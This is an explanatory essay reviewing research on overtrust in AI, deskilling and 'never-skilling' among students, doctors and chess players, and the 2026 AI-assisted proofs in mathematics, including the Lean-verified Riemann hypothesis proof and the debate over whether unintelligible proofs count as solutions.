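People who can't judge an AI's answer may not realise that they can't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that scientists who trust AI tools may believe they understand more than they do. One example is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Keil found in people who overestimated how well they understood bicycles. Scientists may also think they are testing every promising hypothesis when they are testing only the ones that suit AI tools, just as Kitcher's chemists would neglect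 other methods if they all used X-rays. And they may think that AI has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett also review experiments showing that people are more likely to trust AI as tasks get harder and workloads grow, which is when they are least able to check it.

Their article was an argument and did not measure the illusions, but researchers have since measured something close to the first. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found that students who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Students who got guided hints learned the most. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews a study in which people used AI on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. They scored about 3 points above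 the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but that pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI.

Those studies suggest that feeling well informed is a poor guide to whether one understands an AI's explanation, though they tested individuals and so don't show whether whole sciences are narrowing the questions they ask. People can test their understanding better by predicting what the AI will do next. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI's behaviour felt they understood it, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. The doctor of 2045 could test herself by writing down which drugs she expects the AI to recommend for her next patient.

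### Whether trust follows accuracy

When people can see the results, they trust an AI somewhat more if it is more accurate, as the speed-dating and feedback experiments show. But their trust in an individual answer hardly depends on whether it is right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people's confidence ratings after each puzzle were about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

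None of these experiments followed the same people as AI improved, so they can't show directly whether trust grows faster than accuracy. But trust that depends mainly on fluent, confident writing may not grow much, since chatbots already write that way. Someone who is always 77% confident in an AI trusts it too much if it is right half the time and too little if it is right 95% of the time. She would stop trusting it too much as it improved, even if she never got better at judging its answers.

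A user still couldn't tell which answers were wrong, and better AI would give her less practice at spotting them. If she asks ten questions a week of an AI that is right 99% of the time, she will get about five wrong answers a year and may not find out about any of them.

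## What people still know after working with AI

People can lack a skill because they lost it or because they never learned it. The doctor of 2045 may once have been good at diagnosing liver disease and then left it to the AI for ten years, which would be deskilling. Or she may have worked with an AI since medical school and never learned to do it alone, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". Researchers can look for both by testing what people can do without the AI.

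Some studies of what people still know after working with AI have found large losses, and others have found gains. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people kept doing the work they learn from, though a few results don't fit that explanation neatly.

### Practising with answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's maths (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others could use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without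 Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

During practice, GPT Base raised students' marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Everyone then worked without AI. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than a control group that had never had AI, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. The GPT Tutor students' practice marks were therefore a poor guide to what they had learned.

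*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game experiment in which people who did better with AI help tended to do worse without it (the correlation among 97 players was −0.31). On average, players who had used AI did not reliably beat those who hadn't when both played without it, though they rated their own success higher. Only those who often explained their own thinking to the AI did clearly better.

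Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people quicker to give up. They recruited 1,222 Americans online and paid them for taking part, whether or not their answers were right. In two experiments people solved fraction problems, and in a third they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem. After 10 to 15 minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone:

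| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: never had AI | Solved: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions** | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| **Fractions, improved design** | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| **Reading** | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too big. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and people with the AI could meet that requirement without being able to do fractions. In all, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before giving anyone the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

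Extra skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, so people who had used AI also got more of the problems they tried wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that once an AI has finished several tasks in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, and that people who haven't struggled with problems don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the other group had just practised a dozen fraction problems, but that fits the reading experiment less well, because answering five questions teaches people little about how to read.

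How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 12% who said they ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, which suggests people who prefer to work alone are unusually keen or able.

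Participants faced no penalty for skipping a problem, and Liu and colleagues tested them only minutes after they lost access to the AI. Nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next morning.

### Learning more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. In a laboratory, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, some with access to AI and some without. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had used the version with AI access got 63.5% right, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, a gap that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time.

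Cheating explains some of the first gap. Students who had worked with AI broke the rules more often on the immediate test, and excluding those who admitted it roughly halves the measured gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller gain is more believable.

The students in this experiment couldn't use AI to finish early. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could stop sooner. Participants learned about a topic with either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without either tool. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter and less helpful advice. AI may therefore teach people more per minute but still leave them knowing less, because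 they spend less time learning.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that gave people AI during a learning task and then tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up by seven or eight places. The average covers very different tools, though. In six experiments, researchers discouraged some learners from just taking answers, for instance by having the same AI withhold answers or by requiring students to take notes. This raised later scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

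In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who let ChatGPT write their essays got by far the best marks for the first essay. A week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than students who had never had AI. Probably fewer than ten students let ChatGPT write their essays, so this is only weak evidence. Students also overestimate how much AI teaches them. Those who hadn't had access guessed that it would have added about 25 points to their final test score, but the real gain was about 4.

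AI tutors do better when they keep the student working. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, and found equivalent gains among 2,383 participants. One AI tutor matched an expert human at about a 900th of the cost per point gained. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutor that chose each student's next exercise beat a version with a fixed sequence by 0.15 standard deviations on a written exam taken without AI. The experiment doesn't show how much students would have learned without either version.

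Even a good AI tutor helps only students who use it as a tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to much real tutoring. The paper also finds far more evidence that AI tutors teach well in the short term than that the learning lasts and transfers to new problems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, measured only immediate learning. The Turkish students with GPT Tutor had to accept hints because it didn't give them answers, but a student at home can ask another chatbot for the answers.

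Evidence from chess covers a longer period. Chess computers went on sale widely in Western countries from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until the late 1980s. Gaessler and Piezunka used this difference to study more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games. They found that players with access to the computers improved faster. Weaker players gained more, partly because players learn only from a computer that is better than they are. Players with few human training partners also gained more. But those who trained with computers were worse at spotting and exploiting the mistakes that human opponents make.

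Chess players in 1980 could practice against a computer, but they still chose their own moves and couldn't use it in a tournament, so they had good reason to learn from it. Other things about Western and Soviet chess changed in those years, which makes it harder to be sure how much of the improvement came from the computers.

### Homework over months and years

Most students who use AI at home do so without a researcher choosing their tool or setting a minimum study time. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China for up to 30 months. After six months of using AI, students' homework marks were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. But their marks in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Marks in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and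 18% respectively, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

About four-fifths of the AI users appeared to be having AI do their homework. They finished it much faster than even the fastest students without AI and got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. The AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results to them.

These losses amount to 1.4 standard deviations on the monthly exams, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 92nd place. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over seven to nine subjects makes students look more alike than they are in any one subject, so the figure should be roughly halved before comparing it with other research. Even the halved loss would move the student to about 76th place.

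AI may not have caused all of this fall in marks. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in the marks of students who started using AI with changes in the marks of students who never did, and relied on students' own reports of when they had started. If students turned to AI because they were beginning to struggle, their marks would have fallen anyway, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that fall to AI. The pattern in the homework times makes it hard to believe that this explains the whole effect.

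High-achieving students lost more than others, as did boys and younger students. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao's model, in which the students who keep learning are those who can get ahead of the AI. Chinese AI systems could already answer about 90% of ordinary school questions correctly, so very few students, even high achievers, would have been ahead of them.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a milder version of the same pattern in the United States. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school,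 with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Students' times didn't change in supervised tests, where they couldn't use AI.

College students also seem to have retained less. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 60% right before would now get about 53%. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, so the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

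In unsupervised tests the odds of a right answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues think only AI could plausibly explain a fall in one setting and a rise in the other. The rise suggests students were using AI during the tests. But the fall could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

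### Doctors and others who already have the skill

The students in these studies were still learning. The first real evidence that AI might erode a skill people already had came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because some turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the people in whom they would previously have found them.

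*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections to the colonoscopy study, including that patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had really become worse, one might expect them to find fewer adenomas per patient and fewer advanced growths, but the study found no significant fall in either.

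In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 13 Norwegian doctors did colonoscopies before getting AI, then with it, and then after it had gone. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
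| **Inexperienced (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that either group had gained or lost skill by the end. The AI improved the inexperienced doctors' results while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing from it. The figures for that group are uncertain because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using the AI.

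The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results allow for a fall of up to about five percentage points. The Polish study estimated a fall of six points, but the true figure could be as low as 1.6, so both studies would fit a fall of two to five points. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Doctors who gain little from a tool may not come to rely on it, and would then lose little when it is taken away.

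Experience sometimes helps people learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can probably see what is good about a draft and copy it. But Contractor and Reyes also cite research in which adults with less education kept some of their gains after they stopped using AI, and weaker chess players learned the most from computers. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Those who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who just had it do the work.

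So AI doesn't always harm beginners and spare experts. Beginners have more to learn from a good example but are less able to learn from it without help. Experts have more to lose, but they may lose it slowly, and many keep practising.

### Attention, memory and effort

Losing a particular skill is less alarming than losing the ability to think, which newspapers have sometimes claimed is happening. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities that people use for almost everything, such as attention and working memory. They expect people who hand a whole task to AI to lose the skill or fail to acquire it, but think the basic abilities may be safer.

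Cash and colleagues' main reason is that these abilities are hard to change. People who train on memory puzzles get better at those puzzles and hardly better at anything else. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an ability that is hard to improve can still be easy to damage, as happens when people go without sleep. Cash and colleagues also point out that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly. If it does this by making children think hard, AI that does the thinking for them could take away some of the benefit. They leave open what offloading does over many years or in early childhood.

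In the study that started most of the headlines, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. Strömberg and colleagues add that ChatGPT users were worse at recalling their own arguments. Only 18 people took part in the last session, in which some ChatGPT users wrote without it and some of the others wrote with it. Those who switched to writing without ChatGPT remained less engaged.

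That is a very small group for any claim about lasting effects. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the analysis of the brain recordings and points to inconsistencies in the reported results. Even if the recordings are right, weaker connections while a chatbot writes the essay may only mean the person was working less hard. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* reports that Kosmyna herself had to explain that the study hadn't found AI made anyone "stupid".

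Liu and colleagues measured people's willingness to keep trying, which is neither a skill nor a basic ability. It may matter more than either for the forecast, because people with good memories still won't learn a subject like pharmacology if they give up when it gets hard. But if attention and memory survive, people who have lost a skill can learn it again, as long as someone or something can still teach them.

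### Knowledge that people share

The knowledge-collapse model predicts that a society's common stock of knowledge will shrink, which tests of individuals can't measure. Activity on question-and-answer sites gives some indication of whether this is happening. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with maths forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the remaining posts weren't noticeably better or worse, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only the easy or repeated questions.

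In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that visits to the site by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed both social media and AI summaries in search results, and worried that fewer visitors would mean fewer volunteers to write articles.

Neither figure shows that people know less. A programmer who asks a chatbot still gets an answer, and someone who reads an AI summary of a Wikipedia article may learn the same fact. But the programmer's exchange is private, so the next person can't find it, correct it or add to it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a similar worry about software teams, which the researcher Storey calls "cognitive debt". As AI writes more of a system, a team's shared understanding of it can weaken, even though each programmer still finishes her tasks.

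AI might also make people think alike, which Kitcher's example of the chemists suggests would be a problem. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students who had AI were no more alike than other students' essays. Other experiments on writing and brainstorming have found that AI makes people's ideas more similar, so the effect may depend on the task.

AI could also improve what a society knows. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues for deliberately building tools that help people see the world more accurately. Its work on AI for "epistemics" (how people find things out and decide what to believe) covers tools such as AI forecasters and assistants that help decision-makers understand complicated, fast-changing information. A government that consulted a well-tested forecasting system before starting a war might avoid a terrible mistake.

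This is mostly an argument that people can make better decisions with AI at hand, and a minister could do so while knowing less than her predecessors did. It is therefore compatible with the forecast that people will depend on AI, though it makes that dependence look less harmful. Some of these tools could also teach people things they remember, as a good fact-check corrects a false belief. Whether companies build them depends on what users want, and most people in Liu's second experiment wanted just the answer.

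### Months of evidence and decades of forecast

Most of the evidence covers a very short time. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* cites a survey of 44 studies of AI and learning, of which 31 lasted eight weeks or less. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, includes several experiments that measured people within a single session. The Chinese study covers 30 months. The ALEKS records go back ten years, but less than three of those years are after ChatGPT's release. Only the chess study covers about a decade in which people had the machines.

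Short studies could underestimate the harm. Skills build on one another, so a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. The losses in the Chinese entrance exams took two years to appear in full. Short studies could also overestimate the harm, because people adapt. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered exam marks by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% in mid-2025. They suggest that students or their teachers were learning to cope.

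The tests may be out of date by the time the forecast comes true. All of these studies test whether people can still do without AI what people have always done without it. If a hospital's AI almost never fails, a doctor's unaided detection rate matters little to her patients, and she may have used the time saved to learn something that no exam covers. But a test of unaided skill still shows whether she could check the AI's work, teach a student or take over in an emergency.

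Nearly everyone in these studies learned to read and count before chatbots existed, as did their teachers. A child who started school in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, will be old enough for university in about 2036 and could be a doctor in 2045.

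## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that people do not yet understand

Mathematicians are already in something like the position of the doctor in 2045. During 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the most famous case, computers confirmed that the proof was correct before anyone could explain why it worked. Mathematics is therefore the closest real example of a field in which AI has produced knowledge that people lack.

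### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

The main events took about six months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces that its AI has settled the unit distance conjecture, a problem of Paul Erdős's that had been open for 80 years |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down |
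| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude |
| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| 25 November | A version of about 76,000 lines replaces the original 17 million |

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) gives 706 results for the October release, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* (2026) gives 377.

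People had done a lot of the groundwork for Navier–Stokes. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two sides then argued about credit. Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the match that chess players remember as the start of their decline against machines.

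The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives an example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's method estimates about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

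ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimate of the primes. A zero with a real part above ½ would add a wave that exceeds the square-root limit.

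Alpöge (2026) describes steering the work towards combining two ideas that had already been combined in a simpler setting, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He and Claude adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which settled a similar question in an easier setting but used a tool from calculus that doesn't carry over to whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

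### Certainty without an explanation

A much smaller example shows how someone can be sure of a result without knowing why it holds. If you add up the odd numbers in order, the total is always a square: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The claim holds for the first odd number, because 1 = 1². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². This proves the claim for every *n*.

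Someone who checks those steps can be certain of the result and still find it mysterious. A picture explains it. A square with *n* dots on each side grows into the next square when you add a column of *n* dots, a row of *n* dots and one dot in the corner. That is 2*n* + 1 dots in all, so each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next.

A formal proof resembles the algebra, but with every step written out in enough detail for a program to check. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a business's accounts add up without understanding the business.

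Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered them for this one:

- **Is the statement right?** They used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts in number theory had vetted.
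- **Does the code run without errors?** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- **Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one?** Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Lean has had bugs, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share one. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. These checkers give mathematicians a much better second opinion than a voter gets from another chatbot.

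It also answers part of Koskinen's worry about relying on machines that nobody can answer for. Mathematicians don't have to trust Claude because they can trust the checkers, which people wrote and understand. Only the first of Buzzard's questions requires someone who knows the mathematics. That person has to understand the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines, which would take about eight years to read at a line every five seconds for eight hours a day.

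So mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But as Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Mathematicians did learn the outline of the argument very quickly. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps. The first sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, within particular ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would eventually make those sums exceed that limit, so there can't be one. The third uses the fact that zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so there can't be any below it either.

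Specialists find the last two steps familiar. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √*x* transformations and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. People lack an explanation of why the ceiling holds.

### Whether an unintelligible proof is a solution

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but perhaps not a solution. They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI has separated them, and De Toffoli and Duede think a solution needs both. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million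 prize for the problem and says a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede went further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They argue that proof is special because a mathematician can, in principle, check it herself without trusting anyone. She can rerun the checkers on the Riemann proof, but she can't follow the argument.

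They are right that an argument needs to be both readable and correct. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the manuscript, though readable, did not prove it.

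The claim that AI's answers are empty has less support. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, took 49 pages. Superinteressante reports that within a few weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who recognised many of its ingredients as things "that people had toyed with". So people can come to understand an answer soon after it arrives, and they are more willing to spend weeks studying a proof when they know it is right. The Riemann proof may take much longer to understand. Keating's first impression was that its ideas were completely different.

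Even an answer that nobody understands can be useful. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis. On 21 November, they could drop that assumption from all of them. The gain is smaller than it sounds because almost everyone already believed the hypothesis.

The four colour theorem is a difficult case for De Toffoli and Duede's standard. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a very large number of cases, and nobody has yet found a proof that explains it well. Read strictly, the standard implies that the problem is still unsolved, even though mathematicians accept and teach the theorem.

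Mathematics may also advance before people understand its latest proofs. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended Alpöge and Claude's method to a broader version of the hypothesis, though its result takes three published theorems as given. If AI can build on proofs that few people understand, the lack of an intelligible proof won't hold mathematics back as much as De Toffoli and Duede suggest.

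The remaining part of their argument is that mathematicians want to understand. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined Pythiagora, a machine that settles any mathematical question typed into it. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) uses the example to explain why an answer isn't enough. Proofs also contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, which mathematicians value at least as much as the theorem.

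Claude gave them more than Pythiagora would have. Tao points out in Patel's podcast interview *Terence Tao* that a formal proof breaks the argument into small statements, each of which a reader can study alone. She can skip the ones that look standard and concentrate on the unfamiliar ones. The Riemann proof is hard to follow because it is very long and has nothing to guide the reader through it. The AI that recommends three drugs to the doctor of 2045 may have no such steps to show her.

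### Tao's new division of labour

Tao addressed these developments in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, before most of them had happened. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) sets out his argument. He asks readers to suppose, without necessarily believing it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians would be for.

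Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and argues that it is not enough. Solutions can be wrong, so someone has to check them. A correct solution may be incomprehensible, so someone has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the field has to give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof" and put it in the textbooks. Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and considers it the most valuable. He calls all the work that comes after finding and checking a proof "proof digestion".

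By the end of November the Riemann proof had got about halfway:

| Stage | State of the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| **Finding a proof** | Done by Alpöge and Claude |
| **Checking it** | Done by several programs, within a day |
| **Explaining it** | Under way, with people directing AI to write guides |
| **Acceptance and use** | Mathematicians accept the result, but most are still studying the method |
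| **A place in the textbooks** | Not begun |

Tao thinks mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, and that its journals, prizes and hiring rules are suited to scarcity. He expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can digest them. If an expert needed a month to digest each result, a release of 700 would take about 58 years of one person's time. The profession could manage that once, but 700 new results every month would keep 700 experts busy full-time.

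He proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that rule Alpöge should have waited, but because he released the code at once, dozens of people could start checking and explaining it the same weekend. The rule makes more sense for journal submissions, which take up referees' time, than for proofs posted online.

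A few months earlier, Tao had described the human role differently, saying in the March interview with Patel that "hybrid human plus AIs will dominate mathematics for a lot longer". In the same month, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that AI couldn't yet resolve deep conjectures entirely on its own but might soon greatly help people to do so.

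The Riemann proof fits that prediction in one respect, because a person and an AI found it together, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found it without Alpöge's guidance. But it came much sooner than Tao expected. Understanding AI reports that he had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Alpöge also describes a partnership in which the AI did most of the hardest part, which goes beyond smart people using powerful tools.

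The two accounts also give people different roles. In March, people and AI were to find proofs together. In the July lecture, AI finds them and people digest them. Tao was exploring a supposition and hadn't changed his forecast, but the supposition has since come close to being true. If people move to a later stage of the work each time AI takes one over, how long the partnership lasts depends on whether AI can take over every stage.

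### Whether AI will do the explaining too

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, expects AI to surpass people at proving theorems and also at making conjectures and definitions, which many mathematicians consider the highest parts of their work. A good definition often makes a difficult result easy to explain. If he is right, AI is as likely to overtake people in Tao's later stages as in the first.

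Tao told Patel that it may never be possible to train an AI to recognise fruitful ideas the way one can train it to solve problems, because an idea's value depends on what people later do with it. For example, base ten is useful largely because everyone else uses it. This is a better argument for letting people keep a say than for thinking they have better judgment than an AI. Mathematicians can't see the future either, so an AI would only have to guess as well as they do. But if good definitions are partly the ones that mathematicians agree to adopt, mathematicians still have to take part in choosing them.

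AI is already doing a lot of the explaining. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after Alpöge's announcement, and a 265-page version the day after that. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) says he wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality but doesn't prove that inequality, which rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses stated in classical terms. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account that Claude drafted under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which states exactly which steps it accepts without proof.

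These guides appeared very quickly, and none is yet a complete proof that a person can read. People chose what to explain and were open about the gaps. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude came across after being asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague then studied the paper to understand how the result related to earlier work.

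Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed". He says it writes almost flawless prose but often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones. He also worries that it may write too smoothly. When a person writes a proof, the hard parts tend to show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers can see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

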